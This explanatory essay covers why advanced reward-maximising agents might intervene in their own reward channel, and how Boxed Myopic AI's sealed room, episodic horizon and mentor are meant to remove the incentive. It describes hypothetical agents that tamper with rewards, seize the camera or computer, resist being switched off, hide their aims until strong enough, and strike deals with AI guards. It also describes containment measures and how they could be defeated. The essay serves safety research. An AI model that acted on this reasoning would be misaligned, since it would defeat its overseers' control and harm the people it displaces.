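# Why advanced reward-seeking agents would intervene in their own reward, and whether boxing removes the incentive

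## What is a reward learner, and what would it mean for it to control its own reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn how to act from numerical feedback. At each timestep, such a program, called the *agent*, outputs an *action* and receives from the world an *observation*, such as a line of text or a camera image, and a numerical *reward*. The agent is meant to choose actions that maximise the sum of its rewards. The first Go and StarCraft programs to reach expert level learned partly in this way, as did ChatGPT, whose developers trained it both to predict text and to maximise a reward signal.

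Reward learning is attractive because one algorithm might serve for any task. If an agent learns to collect all the reward it can, and its owners give high reward only for a task done well, it has to learn the task. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that this works only while doing the task is the only way to get the reward. Rewards reach an agent through people and equipment, and an agent that gained control of these could get the reward without doing the task. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would, on certain assumptions, seek that control. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter had already designed an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), intended to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It runs in a sealed room and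 counts only the reward that arrives before the door opens.

### What the agent maximises

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the exchange between agent and environment as a cycle: the agent acts, the environment answers with an observation and a reward, and the next cycle starts. The rule that turns the agent's whole history of actions, observations and rewards into its next action is its *policy*. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent compares policies by *expected* reward, the average of the possible totals with each total weighted by its probability. Over m timesteps it maximises

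E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ].

Suppose that on each of ten timesteps, one policy earns a reward of 0.5 for certain, and another earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The expected totals are 5 and 6, so the agent follows the second policy. The designers' intended task affects this calculation only through whatever determines the rewards.

To compute such an expectation, the agent needs to know what its actions lead to. A chess program can have the rules of the game built in. Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that nobody can supply the equivalent for an agent in the real world, so the agent has to learn the effects of its actions from experience.

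### Learning which world it is in

A *world-model* is a hypothesis that predicts the agent's observations and rewards from its actions. A Bayesian agent keeps many world-models at once and gives each a probability. The probabilities it starts with form the *prior*, and those it holds after taking its experience into account form the *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a world-model ν and a history h,

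w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ_ρ w(ρ) · P_ρ(h).

Each model's posterior is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to what then happened, rescaled so that the posteriors sum to 1.

Suppose an agent answers questions for a person who types in a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent has two world-models. In the first, the person rewards brevity, and a short answer earns 1 with probability 0.9. In the second, the person rewards correctness, and a short answer earns 1 with probability 0.3 because the questions are hard. The agent's prior is 0.2 for brevity and 0.8 for correctness. It gives a short answer and receives 1. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that reward gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which rescale to a posterior of 0.43 for brevity and 0.57 for correctness. After a second short answer and a second reward of 1, the posterior is 0.69 for brevity and 0.31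 for correctness.

The model with the highest posterior is called the *maximum a posteriori* model. In the example, it changes from the correctness model to the brevity model at the second reward. Some agents, including BoMAI, plan with this model alone, while others average the predictions of all their models. After the second reward, the expected reward of another short answer is 0.9 under the most probable model and 0.72 under the average.

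If two world-models gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is the same as the ratio of their priors, however long the history is. The two models may still disagree completely about what would happen if the agent did something it has never tried.

### How far ahead rewards count

An agent's *horizon* is the number of future timesteps whose reward counts toward the sum. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his theory, and he gives an example in which changing it reverses the ranking of two plans, even though the agent and its world-model stay the same. In the example, √l days of work earn l days of holiday, so two days of work earn four days off and ten earn a hundred. Each day of holiday yields a reward of 1 and each day of work yields 0. If the horizon is six days, repeatedly working two days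 and taking four off scores 4, while working ten days and then taking a hundred off scores 0. If the horizon is 110 days, the first plan scores 72 and the second 100.

A longer horizon is not always better, either. In this example, the best time to stop working gets later without limit as the horizon grows, so an agent with an infinite horizon works forever and earns nothing. A common remedy is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Hutter objects that this only introduces another arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

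An *episode* is a fixed run of timesteps. The agent maximises total reward within it and ignores any reward that comes later. An agent that chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode is *myopic*. (Cohen uses "very myopic" for an agent that considers only the very next reward.) An episode has a fixed end, unlike a short horizon that moves forward with the agent. Suppose that on day five of a six-day episode, an agent could work for two days to earn four days off. The plan is worth nothing to it, because the time off comes after the episode ends. An agent that always looks six days ahead would count all four days off.

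An agent trying to gain control of its own reward would probably face the effort and risk first and get the benefit later, as in the ten-day stint. Whether it has any reason to try therefore depends heavily on its horizon.

### The route a reward travels

The *reward channel* is the whole physical process that decides a reward value, enters it, transmits it and stores it for the agent. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen illustrates this with an imaginary box that always correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. The agent cannot use the box directly, so someone has to point a camera at it, run character-recognition software on the picture, and send the result down a wire to the agent's program. If a sheet of paper with a different number on it sits between the box and the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper, even though the box is still correct.

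In BoMAI's case the source of the reward is a person, the *operator*, who reads the agent's text on a screen and types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The channel then has at least these links:

| Link | Normal working | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The operator reads the agent's output | Output that conceals its own faults |
| Judgement | The operator settles on a number | Threats or manipulation that raise the number but leave the work as it was |
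| Entry | The operator types the number | Another person, or a machine, at the keyboard |
| Transmission | Cable and operating system carry the number to the agent's program | A device or program that substitutes a different number |
| Storage | The computer holds the number in a memory cell, where the agent's program reads it | An overwrite of the cell |

A change at any link in the chain carries down to the memory cell, which is the only part the learning algorithm reads. Changes don't carry back up the chain, so overwriting the cell leaves the operator's opinion of the work unchanged.

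Cohen and colleagues warn that a reward can change even after the operator has typed it, because it is stored in physical memory. They consider two world-models, one in which the reward is the number the operator gives and another in which it is the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's past equally well. Bayesian updating then favors neither model, so the prior determines which one the agent uses to plan.

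### Tampering with a reward and exploiting a bad one

Agents can also collect undeserved reward without touching the channel, when the reward rule is badly written. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates this from interference with the reward process itself. It distinguishes the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers want done, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" refer to unintended reward from any cause. *Reward tampering* is the narrower term for an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process, and it excludes "gaming" a reward function.

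Their running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At every timestep the program pays

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

and the intended values are θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. By mistake the program starts with the signs reversed. A user stands in the grid, and if the agent passes by, the user corrects both values. The grid also has a tile for each θ, and stepping on a tile flips that value between +1 and −1.

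In a grid with one diamond and two rocks, an agent that pushes in both rocks under the faulty rule observes a reward of 2 per timestep, while the intended reward is −2. If the agent did nothing to keep the faulty rule in place, whoever wrote the rule is to blame. But suppose the agent steps on the diamond tile, so that diamonds and rocks are both worth +1, and then pushes in everything. It now observes a reward of 3 per timestep, while the intended reward is −1. This is tampering, and Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal agent of the standard kind does it here.

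A third agent pushes in the two rocks as the first did, but walks around the user to avoid the correction. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, it tampers too. The user relies on certain conditions under which the program should come to match the intended rule, and an agent tampers when it influences the rule by making those conditions fail. We therefore can't tell from an agent's moves alone whether it has tampered. We also need to know which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the user took for granted, and Everitt and colleagues accept that a standard mathematical description of the environment contains neither.

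They divide tampering further by its target. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback used to train the program. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. *Input tampering* corrupts the information that goes into the program without changing the program itself, as the sheet of paper does. The two types are harder to separate when the reward comes from a human operator, who both takes in the information and decides the reward. Tampering is also harder to distinguish from ordinary exploitation in this case. An agent whose wrong answer happens to convince the operator is exploiting a weak judge, and it is hard to say how much deliberate misleading would count as interfering with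 the judge.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use the phrase *intervening in reward provision* for any action on the reward channel that obtains high reward without the work that the reward should encourage. They remark that a reader of the published lists of specification gaming could blame every case on careless designers. Intervening in reward provision deserves separate treatment because writing the reward rule more carefully does not prevent it. Even a perfectly written rule must reach the agent through a channel, and the agent could act on that channel.

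### AIXI, the ideal case

Most of the theory that follows concerns AIXI, a Bayesian reward maximiser that Hutter introduced in 2000. Its world-models are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. It gives each program of length ℓ bits the prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight, and it discards the programs that contradict its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon, averaged over the programs that remain. Nobody can build AIXI because this calculation is uncomputable, so it is more a definition of ideal behaviour than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains that no agent earns more on average over all computable environments under this prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. The report also notes that AIXI,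 being uncomputable, falls outside its own set of hypotheses and cannot represent itself as a part of the world. Even the average-case result depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is so sure that leaving some fixed policy would bring zero reward forever that it may never learn to act optimally. Cohen and colleagues expect that AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could, and they designed BoMAI as a variant of it.

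An unconfined AIXI with a long horizon can reach its reward channel and has plenty of time to benefit from controlling it. Engineers could instead lock the agent in a room with its operator, let nothing out until the episode ends, and design the agent to count only the reward from that episode. Would it still have a reason to take control of the channel?

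## Why would an advanced reward learner intervene in how its reward is provided?

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) assume that the designers have a perfect measure of success, which no real designer has. The imaginary box described earlier always displays a number that correctly shows how good the world is, and a camera passes that number to the agent as reward. The agent is far more capable than any that existed at the time, plans over a long period, and is not confined. They argue that it would still end up manipulating the camera instead of improving the world.

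### Two explanations for the same rewards

Suppose the camera has watched the box for a year. Whenever the box displayed 0.62, the camera read 0.62 and the agent got a reward of 0.62. To choose its next actions, the agent must predict how much reward they will bring, and two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. On the *distal hypothesis*, reward tracks the state of the world that the designers meant it to report, so here it equals the number on the box. On the *proximal hypothesis*, reward is whatever value the channel delivers, regardless of how that value came about, so here it equals the number the camera reads. The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's own computation. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds that there are many such hypotheses, since reward could equally be the number that travels down the wire behind the camera.

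More observation wouldn't show the agent which hypothesis is right, because their predictions differ only for things it hasn't tried. If reward equals the number on the box, the agent has to improve the world to get more reward. If reward equals the number that the camera reads, the agent can get as much reward by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera as by creating a utopia.

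The designers can't settle the matter with a clearer signal. When they send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may suppose that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation can refute this, and in the version of their abstract on the journal's website they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent can still run an experiment to test the two hypotheses, but the result can only count against the distal one. Every reward in the agent's records came through the channel, so the records always fit the hypothesis that reward is what the channel delivers. They can contradict the distal hypothesis, which ties reward to something further away, because an object can come between that thing and the channel.

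Cohen says in the interview that a reward learner has actions, observations and rewards, and that nobody knows where in its program to put an English sentence like "improve the world" so that the program would choose actions accordingly. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he doesn't call it impossible.

The simplest cases involve cameras and boxes. The University of Oxford's news item about the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile and that could glue a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. In a more complex case, a human operator types in the rewards. The distal hypothesis is then that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and the proximal hypothesis is that it depends on the number that gets into the computer.

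Cohen and his co-authors extend the argument to agents that receive no reward and instead infer a person's goal from recordings of the person's actions. Those actions reliably cause recordings of human-like actions to enter the agent's computer. The agent might take this effect for the goal and then seize the computer to keep such recordings coming. Cohen allows that the proximal hypothesis may look less plausible from the start in this case.

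### The eight premises

Premises 2 to 7 paraphrase the six assumptions Cohen numbers in the interview. He also relies on two conditions he does not number, which are premises 1 and 8.

1. The agent maximises expected reward. Otherwise, finding a new way to get reward would give it no reason to act.
2. It forms hypotheses at least as well as humans. People can think of the proximal hypothesis, so the agent will too.
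3. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, so it runs a test whenever the answer is worth more than the test costs.
4. It has no strong prior bias against the proximal hypothesis. With such a bias, it would treat the distal hypothesis as settled and never check.
5. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
6. Some available course of action gains control of the channel.
7. It can beat weaker opponents who resist, since people will try to stop it.
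8. It counts enough later reward for intervention to pay, because the effort and risk come first.

Researchers dispute whether systems trained by today's methods satisfy premise 1. Cohen defends premise 2 with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns points and test those guesses, then apply what it learned in the remaining plays. He expects difficult, valuable real-world work to require the same ability, though a narrow task might not. He thinks premise 3 could hold because designers deliberately program in rational planning or because a search through many policies happens to find it. He doesn't think the premise is guaranteed, because he has designed an agent for which it fails.

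Premise 6 is weaker than what Cohen assumes. He refers to actions that would let the agent take over the world, because he thinks people would otherwise take the channel back. Momentary control would satisfy the premise as listed, but his conclusion requires lasting control. He also has no separate premise about the agent's time horizon. He says that a very short-sighted agent violates the assumption that the agent loses little by testing, since a test then uses up a larger share of the time it cares about. Separating the two premises is clearer, because an agent might lose little by testing and still have no time left to benefit from the result.

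Cohen and Hutter present the argument to general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In the article, the condition on testing is that the agent can do it without risking much reward, so what matters is lost reward rather than money or effort. The journal abstract concludes that the agent would intervene in whatever arrangement supplies information about its goal. The article goes further and concludes that deploying such an agent is likely incompatible with human survival. This stronger conclusion depends on Premises 6 and 7, because without them the agent may adopt the proximal hypothesis but be unable to act on it.

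### What the test costs and what it is worth

Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent puts a sheet of paper showing 0.9 between the box and the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so its past rewards no longer all match the box. Anyone who knows how the setup is wired could have predicted this, so the only uncertainty is whether the agent runs the test.

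A simple calculation shows when it would. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, g the extra reward per timestep that control of the channel would bring, m the number of timesteps whose reward counts, and c the reward that the agent expects to lose by testing. If we leave out the cost of gaining control, the test is worth running when

p × g × m > c.

Suppose that honest work would earn 0.7 per timestep and control would earn 1, so g is 0.3, and that the agent gives up 3 units of reward to run the test. An agent that counts 100 timesteps should test only if it thinks the proximal hypothesis is at least 10% likely. With a million timesteps, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is enough. Cohen gives the example of an agent that should not test because it finds one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. At most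 5 units of reward are at stake, so the agent can expect to gain no more than about 5 billionths of a unit from learning the answer.

Premises 4, 5 and 8 therefore trade off against one another. A designer who doesn't know how far ahead the agent looks can't say how strongly it must be biased against the proximal hypothesis, or how much reward it must lose by testing, for the test not to be worthwhile.

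### From the test to the fortress

The agent now expects its reward to follow the camera. It could get reward by putting a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera, but Cohen points out that people would notice and switch the agent off. One of his interviewers objected that hacking its own computer would be easier for an agent than conquering the world, so it would probably do that first. Cohen replied that no hypothesis consistent with the agent's past makes the hack a good plan by itself. If reward depends on the value in a memory cell, overwriting the cell gives full reward only until someone restores it or runs a different program, so the agent would also have to prevent that.

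The other interviewer suspected that the fear of interruption alone explained the danger, since even an agent trying to maximize the number on the box might seize power to protect its project. Cohen accepts that it might, but says its project would be to improve the world, because the box is assumed to report how good the world is. If reward instead tracked a person's satisfaction, taking over might lower the reward, since the person might object. The danger comes from the combination of a proximal hypothesis and a workable scheme for gaining power.

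Cohen says the agent will take whatever actions raise its probability of keeping maximal reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. At one reward per second, a million years holds about 3 × 10¹³ rewards. If a failure would lose the agent all of them, the improvement is worth about 28 million units of expected reward. The agent's calculation doesn't count the energy it uses, so on these assumptions it would have reason to build a comet defence and then to keep adding precautions.

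In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. It would want the energy to fortify its camera, and people need some of it to grow food. The agent would win under Premise 7, which is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. Cohen thinks this premise is "pretty clear".

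Cohen thinks other AI systems would be useless as guards if they also maximise long-term reward. The strongest agent could offer to run a program that secures maximal reward for all of them forever, provided the guards don't object. He is no more hopeful about setting two agents against each other, so that one gains whenever the other loses. If both act by showing text to people, for example, the first to lose people's trust loses the contest. These arguments don't cover guards of some other design, which would gain no reward from the deal.

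Premise 6 has less support. It concerns the world as much as the agent, and Cohen offers only his judgement that taking over is probably possible with a rich enough choice of actions, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find a way if one exists. When an interviewer pointed out that large, well-organised groups of people have tried to take over and failed, he agreed that it is hard.

### The same argument for ideal agents

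Earlier writers on ideal agents could reach a similar conclusion in fewer steps because these agents satisfy several of the premises by definition. An entry on the forum LessWrong (2020) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early version of the argument, in which the ideal agent AIXI finds ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do.

Cohen and colleagues make the argument briefly in their 2021 paper on BoMAI. AIXI's world-models include the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's posterior. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and hold its reward at the maximum, AIXI will find and follow it. They describe this as simply the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

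The true hypothesis can come to dominate AIXI's beliefs only after AIXI observes something that distinguishes it from false hypotheses that have fitted equally well. In the 2022 argument, the agent deliberately runs a test to distinguish them, so the argument needs premises 3 to 5, which the short AIXI version does not spell out.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already worked out what happens once the agent knows it can control its reward. They put a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One goes to the environment, and the other is a program that the delusion box runs on the environment's output before the agent sees it. The initial program changes nothing, but a reward learner can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1.

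Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the reward it expects per timestep if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and values averaged per timestep, Ring and Orseau reason that

- using the box is worth at least P × 1, because it yields full reward if the box is there;
- not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box.

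The first quantity exceeds the second once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time P passes two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 by the time P passes 0.91. Both estimates favor honest work, so the agent may well switch earlier. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, so their calculation starts after the test with the sheet of paper.

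"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four kinds of agent, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. The reward learner uses the box and needs to change only its reward, so it still sees everything else and remains fully able to notice threats. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, as does one that seeks to predict its inputs correctly, but both blind themselves by replacing their view of the world with invented data. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it can't learn about the world from data it made up.

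Ring and Orseau then made the agent mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box report 0. The optimal reward learner gets 1 at every timestep while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. Cohen's fortress is the same result in a more realistic setting, where the agent must also protect things like a camera and a power supply. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" instead of theorems. This one applies to an agent that already knows its environment completely.

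### The argument restated for systems trained on reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) moved the discussion from ideal agents to the systems that companies build. It compares exploiting a badly written reward to a corporation's lawyers finding a loophole in the tax code. A corporation that influences how the law gets made is doing something closer to reward tampering.

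Bengio and his co-authors add detail to the premises about power. Skill at hacking, for example, could let a system take over the computer it runs on and so control its reward. A system that aims to preserve itself would have reason to end its dependence on people, who might switch it off. If it were weaker than people, it would do better to hide its aims until it was strong enough. Cohen similarly thinks an agent that can't yet win would avoid anything that looked bad. If both are right, good behaviour from a far-sighted agent is poor evidence about what it would do with more power. Bengio and his co-authors cite the 2022 paper on the danger of systems that can plan over long periods.

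*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also classes reward tampering as a kind of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but later turns out to be wrong. The standard example is an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In the interview, Cohen instead calls such failures a lack of open-mindedness. A more capable agent would notice that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had been indistinguishable, try one of them and update on the result.

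The disagreement affects the remedy. Moving the coin around during training would correct the video game agent's mistake, because the new data would contradict it. But moving sheets of paper in front of the camera would produce data that contradicts the distal hypothesis, which is the one the designers want the agent to keep.

The claim about every joule of energy carries over less well. Bengio and his co-authors say that in practice an agent does not need the best plan, since several will be good enough. An agent that settled for a good enough plan might secure its reward against being switched off but never guard it against comets.

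### Can designers build in a bias towards the distal hypothesis?

Premise 4 fails for some agents, and Cohen himself gives the example of a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is much simpler than one involving a planet, a computer on it, and a program on the computer that judges whether the game has been won. A chess program that favours simple hypotheses would never use a move to test the more complex one. But an agent that must understand computers and cameras to do its work already has most of the more complex hypothesis in its world-model, so the extra complexity is small.

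A moderate bias toward the distal hypothesis would be enough to make the test not worthwhile, if designers knew how to produce it. Under AIXI's prior, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, so if the proximal hypothesis takes 20 more bits than the distal one, it starts at odds of about one in a million. With the earlier figures of 0.3 for the gain and 3 for the loss, the test then becomes worthwhile only for an agent that looks ahead about 10 million timesteps, or four months at one timestep per second. At 50 extra bits, the agent would have to look ahead more than 300 million years.

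One interviewer suggested that the designers could train the agent by putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen imagines that they send this message by pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is the number that the camera reads, unless the button is down", which fits all the data and is only slightly longer. Pressing the button more often wouldn't help, because the one added clause covers every press. He concedes that a designer might add enough different complications to make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis altogether, and would like people to investigate whether that is feasible.

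A strong bias can also favour the wrong thing. Cohen considers an assistant that is convinced from the start that success means hearing phrases such as "perfect, that's great". Designers might want this kind of fixed conviction, but the assistant hears the phrases through a microphone and may still discover that it can control what the microphone picks up. The bias would have to favour the state of the world over every signal of it.

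Another approach gives up premise 1, so that the agent no longer maximises the reward it receives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page by the researcher Bill Hibbard, proposes that an agent should instead evaluate the state of its environment as represented in its own model. ("Wireheading" is the common name for an agent's interference with its own reward.) Such an agent gains nothing by covering the camera, because its model still contains the box. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. His proposal also requires the designers to specify which part of a learned model represents a good world, and they had hoped to use rewards because they couldn't specify that.

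Everitt and colleagues studied designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering. In one, the agent judges future events by the reward rule in force now. Their example is a grid of rocks and diamonds with a faulty rule that gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The ordinary agent flipped the value of diamonds to +1, then pushed in two rocks and a diamond for an observed reward of 3. An agent that judges the same plan by the current rule scores it at 2 − 1 = 1. Pushing in only the rocks scores 2, so this agent leaves the rule alone, although it still carries out the wrong task.

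This protects the rule but not necessarily its inputs. If the present rule uses the camera's number, showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it still scores 1. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that the designs Everitt and colleagues analysed all remove a causal link through which tampering would benefit the agent, and that they differ in whether the objective refers to quantities the agent has observed or to hidden ones. In the camera example, the objective would have to refer to a hidden quantity, the number on the box.

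None of this contradicts the 2022 argument, which concerns what happens when its assumptions hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites it as an analysis of a limiting case, alongside the design conditions that remove the incentive. Cohen urges researchers to design agents that violate at least one of his assumptions. Premise 4 looks likely to hold for an ordinary reward learner that does varied work in the real world, since nobody has shown how to give such an agent the right kind of bias.

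### Can designers make the test too expensive?

Cohen thinks premise 5 is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment that risks little. If the agent tested with the sheet of paper and the distal hypothesis were true, it would still receive the number on the box and would lose only a little time.

Chess is again an exception, because a program that can only move pieces would find it very hard to make the computer record a win that hadn't happened. Designers can therefore make testing harder by limiting what the agent can do, but this also limits its uses. An interviewer suggested leaving the agent its freedom and protecting the equipment with tamper-proof wires and a metal cage. Cohen answered that his argument already treats intervention as so hard that the agent would have to take over the world to do it. Stronger wires make it harder to gain control,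 which bears on premise 6, but an agent may be able to learn what its reward depends on without controlling anything.

Designers might threaten to switch the agent off if they catch it experimenting. That would make visible tests riskier and so favour tests that nobody notices. The threat also wouldn't stop an accident from giving the agent the same evidence. Cohen's claim that both hypotheses fit the past assumes that nothing surprising has happened to the equipment. If a smudge on the lens ever made the camera read a displayed 0.3 as 0.8, and the agent got 0.8, that would refute the distal hypothesis without the agent taking any risk or doing anything wrong.

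An agent that looks far enough ahead may find a test worth running even if it gives up a lot of reward to do so. In the inequality p × g × m > c, making c a thousand times larger only offsets a thousandfold increase in the horizon. Shortening the horizon also makes the test less worthwhile, requires no added security, and reduces what the agent could gain from control once it knew the answer. Cohen says he finds it hard to imagine an agent that cared only about the next hour of reward trying to take over the world. But he cautions that designers should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, because if it could do so within an hour and a half, the signal to stop would never come.

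## How is Boxed Myopic AI built, and how does it choose what to do?

A short horizon is of little use if the agent can keep the episode from ending. In BoMAI's setup, the door to the room opens only after the episode has ended, so if anyone wants to leave early, the episode has to finish first.

### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator, who reads its output on a screen and types back an observation and a reward. The output and the observation are texts of limited length. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

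Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The human operator widens the range of tasks that BoMAI can do, because nobody knows how to program a computer to judge a research agenda or the quality of an argument. A machine could reward simpler work. Cohen gives an example in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post where he invited criticism of an early version of the design. Equipment could read BoMAI's text as an amino acid sequence, make the protein, and set the reward by measuring how the protein behaves. He adds that this would require re-examining how well the box is sealed.

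When the operator presses a button to leave, the computer completes the episode before the door opens. BoMAI receives an empty observation and a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Suppose an episode has 100 timesteps and the operator has been giving a reward of 0.7 at each. If the operator leaves after 40, BoMAI's total is 28 instead of 70. Because no reward is below 0, leaving early can never raise the total. BoMAI also receives all of the episode's rewards before the operator can act outside the room. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

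Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum post, gave an example in which this rule rewards a false answer. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because an operator who reads "yes" will leave and BoMAI will get nothing for the rest of the episode. Cohen conceded that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can convert into a reward without leaving. Dai later suggested a partial remedy, in which the operator can enter one reward for the whole episode at any time. Cohen agreed that this would work and that the single reward could end the episode.

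Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that would keep information in, and they think a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator works inside a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass, and one of these beams is the door button. If sensors detect rising pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

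The hardest part to seal is the solid support that holds up the glass box, since vibrations can travel along it. The proposal is to cancel most of the vibration and bury the rest in random noise, but the detailed engineering is unsolved. Someone outside might also try to locate the operator by the neutrinos that a human body blocks, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

### Planning an episode

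BoMAI makes its main decisions before the first of an episode's m timesteps.

1. It updates its posterior over world-models from its entire history, including all earlier episodes, and picks the most probable model, written ν̂.
2. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor, who is a different person from the operator, controlled the coming episode. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand the episode over.
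3. If it hands the episode over, the mentor chooses every action. Otherwise BoMAI follows the policy with the highest expected reward for the episode according to ν̂.

BoMAI is myopic only because of where the sum of rewards in step 3 stops. It doesn't need a penalty for planning ahead, and its world-model may predict next year's events accurately.

A policy includes a response to everything the operator might type, so BoMAI can adapt during an episode, but it keeps the same world-model until the episode ends. In the earlier example of brevity and correctness, if both rewards had come in one episode, BoMAI would have kept planning with the correctness model until the next episode.

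Cohen and colleagues treat the world-model as a black box, so nobody needs to find its representation of the room or the operator. Hibbard's proposal, by contrast, depends on reading the learned model.

### When the mentor takes over

An agent that always follows its current best plan may never find out that another plan is better. Some learning programs solve this by sometimes acting at random. This can be enough when the environment stays the same and mistakes have no lasting effects, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails in general environments. Letting a curious agent choose its own experiments could be dangerous. When a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked why BoMAI doesn't explore by itself, Cohen answered that under the cleverer exploration methods he had considered, the agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this isn't "a weird cheat code".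 With a mentor, a person chooses the unfamiliar actions.

BoMAI has probabilities for the policies that the mentor might be following, as well as for world-models. Every episode teaches it something about the world, but only the mentor's own episodes are evidence about the mentor. Let w(ν, π) be the probability that BoMAI now gives to world-model ν combined with mentor policy π, and let w′(ν, π) be the probability it would give to the same pair after an episode under the mentor. The *information gain* from that episode is

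Σ w′(ν, π) · log( w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π) ),

summed over all the pairs. It is 0 if the episode leaves BoMAI's beliefs as they were, and it grows the more they change. BoMAI can't know beforehand how the episode will go, so it averages this quantity over all the ways it might go, weighted by their probability in BoMAI's present beliefs. The average is the *expected information gain*, IG, and BoMAI hands the episode over with probability

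min(1, η × IG),

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose.

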